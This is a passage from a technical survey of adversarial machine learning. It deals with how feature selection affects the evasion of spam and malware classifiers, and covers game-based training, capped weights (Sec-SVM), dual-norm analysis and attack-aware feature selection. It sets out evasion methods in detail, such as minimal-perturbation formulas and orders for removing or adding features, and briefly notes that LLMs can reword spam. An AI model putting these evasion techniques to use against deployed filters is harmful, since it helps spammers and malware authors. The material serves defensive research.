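Li and Vorobeychik compared this method with an ordinary SVM and with two versions of an earlier game-based defence, Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction game. The attacker had either 5 queries and a cost budget of 5, or 10 queries and a cost budget of 20. Merging is simple, but on the Enron data it often did much better than both versions of the earlier defence. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, although the ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error there. The paper shows these results as curves,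 with almost no numbers in the text.

One possible reason for uneven results is that merging destroys information. If "cash" is common in honest invoices and "money" is rare there, a classifier that uses the merged feature can no longer distinguish them. Rules based on spelling make this worse because they can merge unrelated words that differ by one letter, such as "money" and "honey" or "free" and "tree".

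Similar words also form chains. "Cash" is one letter from "case", which is one letter from "care", then "cure", then "pure". If a designer requires any two words one letter apart to share a class, "cash" and "pure" must share one too, although they differ in all four positions. If the designer splits the chain anywhere, two similar words fall into different classes, and the spammer can swap one for the other.

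### Training against the attacker's best reply

The second remedy keeps the original features and trains the classifier to expect substitution. It uses a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move and the others see it before they respond. The designer moves first by choosing the weights w of a linear classifier. Each attacker then finds his cheapest evasion. The designer therefore has to choose the weights that will do best after the attackers have replied:

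minimise α Σ ℓ(−w·x) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(w·F(x; w)) + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The first sum runs over benign emails and the second over malicious ones. F(x; w) is the email that the owner of x sends in response to the weights w. The loss ℓ(z) = max(0, 1 − z) is zero for an email on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1, and grows linearly otherwise. The constant α sets the relative importance of false alarms and missed spam. The last term is the L1 penalty from Lasso, so the same calculation selects features and defends against evasion, and a feature can be kept either because it improves ordinary predictions or because it blocks an evasion.

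The difficulty is F. Any change to the weights may change every attacker's reply, so standard training methods do not apply. Li and Vorobeychik rewrite the problem as a *mixed-integer linear program*, which has a linear objective and linear constraints but restricts some of its variables to whole numbers. Such a variable, equal to 0 or 1, records whether attacker j uses altered email a. Another, rₐ, equals 1 if email a gets past the filter. The program then requires, for every altered email a,

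cost of attacker j's chosen email ≤ cⱼ(a) + M(1 − rₐ)

where cⱼ(a) is what email a would cost him and M is a very large number. If email a gets through, the last term vanishes, and the attacker's choice may not cost more than a. If the filter catches a, the large number makes the constraint irrelevant. Together these constraints force each attacker to use his cheapest successful evasion. An attacker whose cheapest evasion exceeds his budget keeps his original email.

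The full program is too large to solve in practice. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Li and Vorobeychik say it has on the order of m × 2ⁿ constraints, for m malicious emails and n features. With 100 emails and only 30 features, that is about 107 billion. They shrink the program in two ways.

Clustering reduces the number of attackers by grouping the malicious emails into 100 clusters and letting the average of each cluster stand for all its members. Using 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the best error rate and saved a lot of time, probably because the data contained few distinct kinds of spammer.

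*Constraint generation* reduces the number of possible attacks. The program starts with a small random set of altered emails and goes through a loop:

1. Solve the program for the current set of attacks to get the weights.
2. Run the simulated spammer against those weights for each cluster.
3. Add any new evasions to the set, and return to the first step. Stop when no new ones turn up.

In the toy filter, "cash" adds little on ordinary data, so feature selection would discard it, and the first round might give it a weight of zero. The simulated spammer then replaces "money" with "cash" and gets past the filter. Once this email is in the set, a zero weight for "cash" leaves a large error in the second sum, so the next solution gives the word a positive weight.

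Something like this seems to have happened in the experiments, where the trained classifiers had more non-zero weights as the attackers' query budget grew. This is less ambiguous evidence for keeping more features than the plots the reviewers disagreed about, because the optimisation determines the number of features and no one has to interpret a flat curve. The result assumes a linear classifier and Li and Vorobeychik's own model of the spammer.

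The method also had much lower error under attack than the ordinary SVM and the earlier game-based defences on all three data sets. However, the test favoured it, because the spammers used in testing ran the same kind of search as those used in training, while Brückner and Scheffer's method was designed for features that can take any numerical value and does not account for substitutes.

Scale is the more serious limit. According to the 2014 paper, clustering and constraint generation make realistic problems solvable, but Li and Vorobeychik reported in 2018 that the method handles only dozens of features. The Enron data had 3,000, so a designer would have to cut the list to a few dozen by some other means before running the program. That first cut could discard "cash", and the program could not then restore it.

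Their 2018 alternative repeats adversarial training in rounds, recomputing the attackers' responses each time. It works with any classifier, can handle thousands of features, and usually stopped within 5 to 20 rounds. If the simulated attackers always find their best response, the final training loss is an upper bound on the smallest loss any classifier could achieve under attack. The method performed nearly as well as the game and held up fairly well when the assumed attacker differed from the one in the test. Like any retraining, it cannot make up for the loss of "cash" once that word has been dropped from the feature list. Zhang and colleagues simulate attacks earlier, during feature selection.

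### Who decides what is equivalent

Both 2014 remedies take the equivalence classes as given when they defend against substitution. The paper mentions synonyms and misspellings as possible members, but its main Enron experiments build the classes from letter changes, so they test misspellings such as "claerance" for "clearance" more than synonyms such as "cash" for "money". Li and Vorobeychik told the reviewers that they meant these classes to illustrate the general point.

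Later researchers have tried to build classes of synonyms automatically. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) represents words as points in a space where words with similar uses tend to lie close together. It goes through the words from most to least frequent, looking at up to k neighbours of each within a distance δ. If any of these neighbours already has a code, the word takes the code of the nearest one that does. Otherwise it gets its own. If k or δ is too small, synonyms get different codes, and if either is too large, unrelated words share one, so the researchers chose both values by experiment.

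A word's neighbours can be poor substitutes for it. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists the replacements that automatic methods propose for "team". A method based on distances between words produces "group" and "squad", but also "machine", "computers" and "chore". A language model that fills in the missing word produces "helicopter", "rocket" and "investor". A filter that merged all of these words would lose accuracy in exchange for robustness to swaps that no spammer would make.

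*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) measured this loss for misspellings. The attacker could make one edit to every word in a sentence, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million variants under this rule. The defence gives similar words a shared code before the language model BERT processes the text. It maps an unlisted misspelling to the code of the most frequent word that could have produced it, so it can handle many strings that a fixed vocabulary would not include.

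They tried two ways of forming the classes. The first merges whole chains of words that could turn into the same misspelling. The second starts with every word separate and merges two classes only while the gain in *stability*, meaning that variants of a word share a code, outweighs the loss of *fidelity*, meaning that different words keep different codes. The results are averages over six language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive:

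| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | At most 6.6% |
| Spelling corrector | 78.2% | At most 35.3% |
| Merging whole chains | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Balancing stability and fidelity | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The figures for merging are worst cases, because the variants of a sentence usually share so few codes that a computer can check them all. For the other two defences, the researchers could only search for successful attacks, so the true accuracy under attack may be lower than reported. The results strongly support merging when the attacker's options are well defined. Losing 10.1 percentage points of accuracy when there is no attack would be hard to accept in a spam filter, though the tasks here were not spam filtering and the attack allowed far more misspelling than most readers would tolerate. Jones and colleagues think the method extends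 easily to synonyms, but expect inserted sentences and rearranged grammar to be harder.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) replaced words with synonyms in Enron emails. One neural filter's accuracy fell from 98.56% to 96.34%, and another's from 98.40% to 96.83%. These losses are small, but accuracy averages over spam and legitimate mail, so it can hide a larger change in one of them. In the first filter, errors on one class rose from 39 to 228 while errors on the other fell from 58 to 19. The comparison also doesn't measure how much feature selection adds to the danger.

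Spammers no longer need a list of synonyms, because large language models are cheap, widely available and able to replace whole sentences, while an equivalence class covers only single words. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) examines how well SpamAssassin detects spam that such a model has reworded.

Equivalence classes look more practical where the number of ways to do something is limited, as with system commands or the functions in a published specification. The audit in the previous section groups features by the malicious effect they record, and these groups can serve as a first draft of the classes. After selection, the designer can look for classes with some members kept and others discarded, replace the kept features with the discarded ones in a set of detected malware samples, and count how many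 samples the classifier now misses. If it misses many, the designer can restore the discarded feature or merge it with the kept one. The designer should then check the false positive rate again, because the restored or merged feature will also occur in benign objects.

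## Deciding how many features to keep

Substitution is one reason to keep features that look redundant. Another is that a classifier with few features usually has to give some of them a lot of weight, so an attacker can evade it by changing only those. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which feature selection reduced the number of changes needed for evasion. The rise in the best number of features on the Enron emails also suggests that it helps to keep more features.

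Bao and colleagues claim to "empirically disprove" the idea that feature selection weakens a classifier, and report that classifiers with fewer features were several times more secure. Most of the disagreement comes from the two sides measuring the size of an attack differently.

### The Lasso experiments

Bao and colleagues first consider overfitting. In a small simulation, they drew ten points from each of two classes that differed in one feature, then added a second feature that was pure noise. An SVM trained on the useful feature alone put its boundary close to the correct place. An SVM trained on both features tilted its boundary to fit the noise, which left a larger region where the classifier was wrong and an attacker could place samples. Because this SVM gave weight to the noise feature, the attacker could also change that feature to affect the classifier's output.

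They then tested the idea on three real data sets:

| Data | Samples in each class | Candidate features |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s and 9s (from the MNIST collection) | 7,293 and 6,958 | 784 pixels |
| Ransomware and benign programs | 828 and 942 | 232 frequencies of system calls |
| Malicious and benign PDFs | 5,993 and 5,951 | 114 keywords |

On each dataset, they trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, with the Lasso penalty, and varied the penalty's strength to get classifiers with different numbers of features. They then looked for the smallest change that would flip a sample's label. Their attack follows the gradient of the classifier's error and pulls the sample back whenever it exceeds a distance budget. It repeats this with other budgets until it finds roughly the smallest one that works. The attack operates in feature space and can raise or lower any feature, even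 in ways that would break a real PDF or program.

The researchers measured distance in three ways. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest absolute change to any single feature. An attacker with a small L∞ budget can change every feature, but only slightly.

On the digits, evading the classifier with all 784 features took three times as much total change, measured by raw L1 distance, as evading the one with 10, which supported the usual view. The L2 distance was about the same for every classifier except the smallest, which was easier to evade. Classifiers with fewer features were harder to evade only when measured by L∞ distance.

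Bao and colleagues consider these raw figures misleading, because the same change is a larger proportion of a shorter feature list. They therefore divide each distance by the largest distance possible when every feature runs from 0 to 1:

relative distance = smallest successful distance / f^(1/p)

where f is the number of features and p is 1, 2 or ∞. This divides the L1 distance by f and the L2 distance by √f, and leaves the L∞ distance unchanged. By this measure, the 10-feature classifier was harder to evade than the full one by a factor of 4 for L1, 7 for L2 and 10 for L∞. The L1 results don't fit together, however. If the raw distance is three times larger with 784 features than with 10, the relative distance should be about 26 times smaller, since 78.4 / 3 ≈ 26. The direction is the same either way.

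They average the three relative distances into a security score, which they compare with accuracy:

| Data | Features kept | Security score compared with all features | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | About 2 times | About 1.5% |
| Digits | 10 | 5 times | About 4.5% |
| Ransomware | 50 | 2 times | Very small |
| Ransomware | 10 | About 3.5 times | About 6% |
| PDFs | 10 | About 1.7 times | 0.3% |

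The L∞ attack counts most in this score. The average change per feature can't exceed the largest change, so the smallest relative L∞ distance is at least as large as the other two. But an attacker can't make a word slightly present in an email, so L∞ is the least realistic of the three measures for a spam filter with yes-or-no features.

### Does the attacker pay for a proportion?

Suppose a spammer can get past a 10-word filter by changing 2 words and past a 100-word filter by changing 8. The relative distances are 20% and 8%, so by that measure the short filter looks more than twice as secure. But the spammer would much rather face the short filter, because he has to damage only 2 words of his sales pitch instead of 8. The 92 words he leaves unchanged against the long filter don't add to the damage.

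Dividing by the number of features would make sense if changing a larger proportion of them made an attack easier to notice. Bao and colleagues argue that it does, and that a second detector could look for unusual feature vectors. To support this, they compared altered samples with ordinary ones using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two groups of samples differ. The discrepancy between these groups was 10 to 100 times larger than between two groups of ordinary samples, and it grew as the number of features fell.

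This is weak evidence that fewer features make attacks easier to notice. On the digits, the discrepancy between the two ordinary groups grew at about the same rate, so the attacks did not stand out any more against normal variation than before. Part of the growth also comes from the formula, which measures the similarity of two vectors x and z as

K(x, z) = (x · z) / (‖x‖₁ ‖z‖₁)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x. If x and z both consist of f ones, then K = f / f² = 1/f. Going from 784 features to 10 multiplies this by 78 without any attack at all. The statistic also compares whole groups, while a filter has to judge one email at a time.

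The experiments therefore don't refute the original claim. In Bao and colleagues' own raw L1 results on the digits, feature selection reduced the total change an attacker needed to evade the classifier. Their L∞ result is more interesting because it favours keeping fewer features even without dividing by the number of features.

### How the type of attack reverses the answer

For linear classifiers, a short piece of mathematics explains why the results differ. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, works out how far an attacker with a fixed budget can lower the score g(x) = w · x + b. The answer uses the *dual norm* of the weights:

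largest fall in score = budget × ‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* = the maximum of w · z over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1

In words, the dual norm is the most damage that one unit of change can do. It depends on how the attacker's budget counts change:

- With an L1 budget, the attacker does best by spending everything on the feature with the largest weight. The dual norm is that weight's absolute value.
- With an L2 budget, he spreads the change in proportion to the weights. The dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weight vector.
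- With an L∞ budget, he can move every feature by the full amount at once. The dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

For example, one classifier might have two features, weighted 2 and 1, and another might have eight features, each weighted 0.5. A malicious sample scores 1 on both classifiers, and the attacker can move each feature in the direction that lowers the score.

| Attack | Score with weights (2, 1) | Score with eight weights of 0.5 |
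|---|---|---|
| Change one feature by 1 | 1 − 2 = −1, passes | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, flagged |
| Change the sample by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 × 2.24 = −0.12, passes | 1 − 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.29, flagged |
| Shift every feature by 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1, flagged | 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, passes |

Which classifier is more secure depends on the attack. The one with the longer feature list is safer against an attacker who changes one feature completely, and the one with the shorter list is safer against an attacker who changes every feature slightly.

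In the same example, dividing by the number of features hides a difference between the two classifiers. To bring the score down to zero, an attacker with an L1 budget needs a total change of 1/2 = 0.5 against the first classifier and 1/0.5 = 2 against the second, which is four times as much. Dividing these totals by 2 and 8 features, respectively, gives 0.25 in both cases.

The dual norm also determines which penalty to use in training. Russu cites a theorem by Xu and colleagues that training an SVM to withstand the worst changes within a budget is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. The penalty should therefore be on the largest absolute weight if the attacker is L1, and on the sum of the absolute weights, which is Lasso, if the attacker is L∞. Bao and colleagues tested Lasso partly against the L∞ attack, which it suits best, and that was the attack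 where it helped without rescaling.

Russu compared classifiers that distinguish handwritten 9s from 8s. An SVM with a penalty on its largest weight better resisted attacks that changed a few pixels a lot, while a standard SVM, which uses the L2 penalty, better resisted attacks that changed many pixels a little.

The formula gives an upper limit, and real attacks often fall short of it. If features run from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes two features of the first classifier completely can lower its score by 2 + 1 = 3, although the formula allows 4. He also can't delete a word that the email doesn't contain. The formula still shows why extra features with small weights do so little harm when an attacker changes only a few features. He will change the ones with larger weights first. If he can shift every feature at once, each extra weight adds to the damage.

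An earlier comparison of L1 and L2 penalties shows how much the result depends on the simulated attacker. According to Bao and colleagues, *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (2014) found that Lasso (L1) classifiers lost accuracy more slowly than L2 classifiers as attacks grew stronger. But the attacker in that study chose features at random, and such an attacker may waste many changes on features that Lasso has dropped. A spammer who knew the weights would avoid those features.

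### Measuring how evenly a classifier spreads its weight

If one large weight is a weakness, a designer might want a quick way to check how evenly a classifier spreads its weight. Researchers have proposed a measure called *weight evenness*, which Zhang and colleagues give in a form equivalent to this:

E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)]

Here d is the number of features and s_k is the share of the total absolute weight held by the k largest weights. For the weights (3, 1, 1, 1), the total is 6, and the cumulative shares are 3/6, 4/6, 5/6 and 6/6, which add up to 3. So E = 2/3 × (4 − 3) = 0.67. Four equal weights would give 1, and a single non-zero weight would give 0.

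Evenness takes much less computation than the hardness of evasion because it doesn't require simulating attacks. To test whether it could serve as a substitute, Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear spam classifiers on 200 samples each and computed both measures for every classifier. The correlation was almost zero, which surprised them because it contradicted the intuition behind earlier studies.

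Evenness seems to fail because it uses only the weights and ignores the data. For example, a classifier with four weights of 1.5 has perfect evenness, but if a typical spam email scores only 1, the spammer can get through by removing one word. A weight of 3 on a word that almost never occurs in spam lowers evenness without helping the spammer, who rarely has that word to remove.

The result shows that evenness is a poor way to choose between finished classifiers, but it does not show that large weights are harmless. If the 200 classifiers all had similar evenness, the correlation could be close to zero even if forcing the weights to be much more even would help.

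### Capping the weights in DREBIN

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis and colleagues tested what happens when a designer limits the weights directly. They used DREBIN, the Android malware detector, whose standard version is a linear SVM with yes-or-no features. Their Sec-SVM minimises the same function as the standard SVM, with one extra condition for every weight:

lower limit ≤ wₖ ≤ upper limit

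The training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps, as usual, but after each step it moves any weight that has passed a limit back to that limit. Because this changes training very little, the method works on large data sets, unlike the game-based training of Li and Vorobeychik.

If a cap keeps every weight at or below 0.5 in absolute value, one change can lower the score by at most 0.5, so malware that scores 3 needs at least six changes to reach 0. With weights of up to 2.5, two changes could be enough. The cap also forces the classifier to use more features, because raising a score by 3 takes at least six present features with positive weights. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and sparsity, since a secure classifier has to rely on many features that may be redundant.

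Their data contained 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. The extractor produced more than a million features, from which they kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between the two classes. They trained on 30,000 apps at a time and averaged the results over ten runs. To choose the caps, they tried several values and scored each combination by

detection rate without an attack + 0.01 × average detection rate under attack

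where the second term averages over attacks with more and more changes. The small factor of 0.01 kept the search from giving up much ordinary detection in return for security.

They compared Sec-SVM with the standard SVM and with an older method that evens out the weights by averaging 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the samples and half of the features. Without an attack, the averaged classifier detected more than 96% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and the other two did slightly worse.

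The attacker in the main test knew all the weights and went through the features from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, adding those that counted towards benign and removing those that counted towards malicious. The attacker could not remove anything from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, because that would stop the app from working properly.

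| Classifier | Largest absolute weight (average) | Changes that cut detection to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 2.5 | 2 |
| Average of 50 SVMs | About 1 | Between the other two |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 15 |

The table gives no number for the averaged classifier because the paper shows its result only as a curve. Sec-SVM withstood 7.5 times as many changes as the standard SVM, which Demontis and colleagues round up to about ten. Both used the same 10,000 features, so the improvement came from how Sec-SVM distributed weight among them. The experiment doesn't test whether keeping 5,000 or 50,000 features would have been safer.

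The number of changes an attacker must make may understate Sec-SVM's improvement over the standard SVM. Against the standard SVM, the attacker mostly added features, such as a permission that only 0.05% of malware requests. Sec-SVM mostly forced him to remove features instead, such as a call that looks up the phone's network operator, which occurs in 46% of malware. The caps chosen by the search allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of benign apps, so adding benign features achieved less. Removing a call is harder than adding a permission, because the attacker has to encrypt the code that makes the call, which can introduce other suspicious calls or break the app.

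These were feature-space attacks, and the researchers built no working apps for them. They also ran real malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises an app's code but doesn't target any particular detector. All the classifiers still detected at least 90% of the disguised malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

Demontis and colleagues concede that Sec-SVM, which caps the feature weights, may still not perform well enough against an attacker who knows the classifier well, and they recommend retraining it often. After many changes, the altered malware had almost the same feature vectors as benign apps, and no cap on the weights can fix that problem.

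### Choosing for a given attacker

A designer should first decide how to measure the attacker's effort. If the attacker has to add or remove whole words, permissions or system calls, the natural measure is the number of changes. The designer should then limit the largest weight and keep enough informative features for the classifier to work under that limit. If the attacker can easily make small changes to many numerical features, such as the pixels of an image, Lasso and a shorter list of features are the better choice. The L2 penalty is suited to defending against an attacker whose effort is measured by Euclidean distance.

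Some detectors have to be small, for example because they run on a phone. For these, Russu proposes a penalty that combines Lasso with a limit on the largest weight:

(1 − ρ) × (sum of absolute weights) + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

The weights are sparse when ρ is near 0 and even when it is near 1. In the earlier example, the penalty is 3 − ρ for the two-feature classifier and 4 − 3.5ρ for the eight-feature classifier. If both fit the data equally well, training selects the two-feature classifier when ρ is below 0.4 and the eight-feature classifier when it is above.

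These rules apply to linear classifiers. For non-linear SVMs, Russu argues that the kernel, the function that measures how similar two samples are, matters more than the penalty.

The rules also don't give an exact number of features, so the designer still has to compare candidates:

1. Train classifiers with several list lengths and several caps or penalties.
2. Set all of them to the same false positive rate, and discard any that detect too little malware without an attack.
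3. Attack each one with larger and larger budgets, using the kind of change that the real attacker would make.
4. Compare detection rates at the same raw budget, without dividing by the number of features.

If two candidates do about equally well, the longer list is the safer choice against substitution.

A single cap treats all features as equally easy to change. Sec-SVM can also give each feature its own cap, so a designer could allow a larger weight on a feature that the attacker can hardly alter. Demontis and colleagues mention this option but expect that equal caps may often be preferable in practice, because it is difficult to tell which features are hard to manipulate.

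## Selecting features by simulating attacks

Zhang and colleagues, whose method first appeared in a journal in 2015, simulate an attack each time the selection algorithm considers adding or removing a feature. The algorithm can then keep a feature that hardly improves accuracy because it makes evasion harder. A designer who attacks only finished classifiers tests the security of just a few feature lists, because selection has already ruled out the others.

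### Accuracy plus hardness of evasion

The designer decides how many features to keep, and the method looks for the subset θ of that size with the highest value of

G(θ) + λS(θ)

G is the classifier's accuracy without an attack, S measures how hard the classifier is to evade, and λ is the weight on S. When λ = 0, this is ordinary wrapper selection.

There are more than 10¹⁰⁷ ways to choose 100 features out of 500, so no computer can try them all. The algorithm changes one feature at a time:

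1. Start with no features (forward selection) or with all of them (backward elimination).
2. Try every possible next step, which means adding each unused feature in turn or removing each used one.
3. For each resulting subset, estimate G and S by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the classifier on most of the data and tests it on the rest.
4. Divide λ by the largest S in this round.
5. Make the change with the highest total, and go back to step 2 until the list has the right length.

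Step 4 divides by the largest S because S tends to grow with the length of the list. Without this step, if a spammer had to change 2 words to evade a short filter and 10 to evade a long one, S would count for five times as much late in the selection as early on. Rescaling keeps the security term between 0 and λ. Bao and colleagues instead divided by the number of features, which distorted comparisons between long and short lists. Here, all the lists in a round are equally long, so dividing by the largest S does not change which of them is hardest to evade.

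Suppose three words are competing for the next place in a spam filter:

| Next word | Accuracy G | Changes needed S | Total with λ = 0.5 | Total with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offer | 0.960 | 2.0 | 1.360 | 1.680 |
| winner | 0.955 | 2.4 | 1.435 | 1.819 |
| dear | 0.930 | 2.5 | 1.430 | 1.830 |

The largest S is 2.5, so the total for "offer" with λ = 0.5 is 0.960 + 0.5 × 2.0/2.5 = 1.360. Accuracy alone would select "offer". With λ = 0.5 the algorithm selects "winner", and with λ = 0.9 it selects "dear", giving up three percentage points of accuracy. Both values of λ weight security heavily. Even at 0.5, having an S 2% below the highest lowers a subset's total as much as losing a whole percentage point of accuracy.

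### Finding the cheapest evasion

To estimate S, the algorithm has to find the smallest change that gets each malicious sample past the classifier. For a linear classifier and Euclidean distance, there is a formula:

x′ = x − g(x) · w / ‖w‖²

If the weights are (2, 1) and the sample's score is 1, the attacker lowers the two features by 0.4 and 0.2. This brings the score to 0, and even a tiny further step in the same direction lets the sample evade detection.

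Non-linear classifiers have no such formula, so Zhang and colleagues use gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that lowers a function fastest. Each step lowers the classifier's score while the sample is still flagged, and once the sample evades detection, the steps move it closer to the original. If a step pushes a feature outside its allowed range, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed value. The search stops when the distance to the original hardly changes, or after a maximum number of steps.

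This search can get stuck. One of the classifiers in the experiments is an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures the similarity of two samples as

k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

The similarity between two samples falls almost to zero when they are far apart. The score is therefore nearly flat far from all the training data, and a search that starts from a malicious sample there has no slope to follow. So the algorithm searches twice, once from the malicious sample and once from the nearest sample that the classifier labels benign, working back towards the malicious one. It keeps whichever result is closer to the original malicious sample.

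Even two searches may miss the smallest change that evades the classifier, in which case S is too high. The algorithm could then select a subset because the search works badly on it, even though a better attacker could easily evade the classifier. The method also requires a score with a gradient, so in this form it cannot select features for decision trees or random forests.

Words and keyword counts can't change by fractions, so the algorithm uses the gradient to pick the features that should matter most, tries changing each by one unit in the right direction, and keeps the best result. On the six-word toy filter, it would disguise "cheap" and add "meeting". For a linear filter with yes-or-no features, always making the largest available reduction gives the true minimum, so S is more reliable there than for the RBF classifier.

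### What the search costs

Forward selection of 100 words out of 500 tests 500 subsets in the first round, 499 in the second and 401 in the hundredth:

500 + 499 + … + 401 = 45,050

Five-fold cross-validation trains a classifier five times per subset, or 225,250 times in total. An SVM's parameter C controls how heavily training penalises errors, and Zhang and colleagues chose it from 21 values using another five-fold cross-validation. If the algorithm repeats this choice for every training, the total rises 105-fold, to about 24 million.

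Ordinary forward selection trains just as many classifiers, so the extra computation comes from simulating the attacks. The training set in the spam experiment held about 1,250 spam emails, and attacking each one once per feature subset takes about 56 million simulated attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers usually run feature selection offline, where extra hours may not matter. The extra time matters more to a designer who retrains often, as Demontis and colleagues recommend for their own detector.

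The computation required also limits which features the method can consider. The emails contained more than 20,000 distinct words, and the researchers first cut these to 500 with an ordinary filter method based on information gain, a form of mutual information. They report no significant loss of accuracy. But the filter took no account of attackers, and it removed more than 97% of the words before the first simulated attack.

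### The spam and PDF experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of data. In the PDF data, each feature is the number of times a keyword occurs in the file. The keywords name the types of object the file contains.

| | Spam | PDF malware |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails (TREC 2007) | 5,591 benign and 5,993 malicious files |
| Candidate features | 500 words, present or absent | 114 keyword counts, capped at 100 |
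| Classifier | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
| Selection | Forward, λ = 0.5 | Backward, λ = 0.9 |
| Training and test samples per run | 2,500 and 2,500 | 500 and 500 |
| Number of runs | 5 | 10 |
| Strongest attack | 20 words added or disguised | 50 keywords added |

The PDF attacker could only add keywords, because removing an object can corrupt the file. In both experiments, the researchers compared their method with an ordinary wrapper that chose the same number of features by accuracy alone. They measured detection at a false positive rate of 1% and simulated attackers with full and limited knowledge. In the spam test, the attacker with limited knowledge trained a substitute classifier on only 500 emails.

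The spam experiments compared lists of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. Without an attack, the ordinary wrapper sometimes detected slightly more spam, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under attack, the new method always detected significantly more, whatever the attacker knew. But even with the new method, a spammer with limited knowledge could still get an email through almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

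The PDF results, for lists of 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords, are less certain. In most cases the new method had the higher average detection rate under attack, partly because it favoured keywords that are more common in malware, and it lost no significant accuracy without an attack. But detection varied widely between runs, which the researchers attributed to the small training sets and the non-linear boundary. Against an attacker with full knowledge, few differences were statistically significant. Against one with limited knowledge, the researchers report significant differences only for the three shorter lists, once the attacker could add more than three keywords.

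The spam experiment is therefore good evidence for the method, but the PDF experiment doesn't settle whether it helps in the worst case. Both tests also favoured the method, because the attackers used nearly the same search that had guided the selection and changed feature values without building real emails or files. Each comparison used feature lists of the same length, so the results show that the choice of features matters, but not how many a designer should keep.

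### Setting λ from a tolerated loss

If λ is too small, the classifier remains easy to evade, but if it is too large, the selected features predict poorly and detection falls with or without an attack. Zhang and colleagues first set a limit on how much detection without an attack could fall, which was 1% at a false positive rate of 1%. They then tried λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 by cross-validation on the training data and chose the highest value that stayed within the limit.

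Some invented figures show how this works:

| λ | Detection without an attack | Average detection over attacks of 0 to 20 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 96.8% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 96.2% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 63% |

If the designer tolerates a loss of one percentage point, detection without an attack must stay at 96% or more, so the designer should choose λ = 0.5. A designer who could accept a loss of three points would choose 0.9. If the last column had peaked at λ = 0.1, 0.1 would have been the right choice, because a higher λ would have lowered detection in both columns. The designer must not use the test data to choose λ, or the final results will look too good.

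Trying more values gives a finer choice, but each value needs its own selection run in every fold, so even three values and five folds take 15 runs.

Fixing the false positive rate at this stage also partly corrects a weakness in the criterion. The algorithm computes G and S at the classifier's default threshold, and a classifier that flags more samples of every kind is harder to evade. S can therefore be higher for a subset because it produces more false alarms, and when λ is large, the loss of accuracy may not offset the increase. A designer could avoid this by setting every candidate classifier to the same false positive rate before measuring S.

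### Looking for a cheaper method

Zhang and colleagues knew of no way to estimate security without simulating attacks. They had tested the obvious shortcut for linear classifiers, which is to measure how even the weights are, and it failed. They suggested looking instead at stability, which is whether a selection method keeps choosing the same features when the training data change slightly.

In *Robusta*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) compared a stable method with their own, which replaces the simulated attack with random noise. Robusta uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward. It sorts the features into six queues, three ranked by ordinary measures of predictive power and three by those measures combined with a robustness score. At each step, the program takes the next feature from one of the queues, so it tests one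 new subset where forward selection would test hundreds. The reward is high if the classifier labels samples correctly both before and after the program adds noise to them. Training took 4,000 steps, and the whole process took one to four hours on a single machine.

Computing the robustness score requires attacking only one network, trained with all the features. The score uses Integrated Gradients, a technique that divides a change in a network's output among the features responsible. On handwritten digits, restoring the 40 highest-scoring pixels to their original values corrected the classification of about 90% of the attacked images, compared with about half for 40 random pixels.

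The results on SpamBase, a set of emails described by word and character frequencies, look impressive until one reads the third column:

| Selection method | Features kept | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable selection | 22 | 91.7% | 18.1% |
| Mutual information | 4 | 85.1% | 14.0% |
| Concrete autoencoder (a neural network) | 4 | 80.4% | 49.7% |
| Lasso | 4 | 80.1% | 55.4% |
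| Robusta | 4 | 77.3% | 68.0% |

A filter that misclassifies more than a fifth of ordinary email is of little use, however well it resists attack. The attack could also shift every feature at once by about 3% of its range, and shorter feature lists do better against this kind of attack. That may partly explain why stable selection, which kept 22 features, did poorly. Still, the result does not support the idea that stability can substitute for security. The paper does not compare Robusta with Zhang and colleagues' method.

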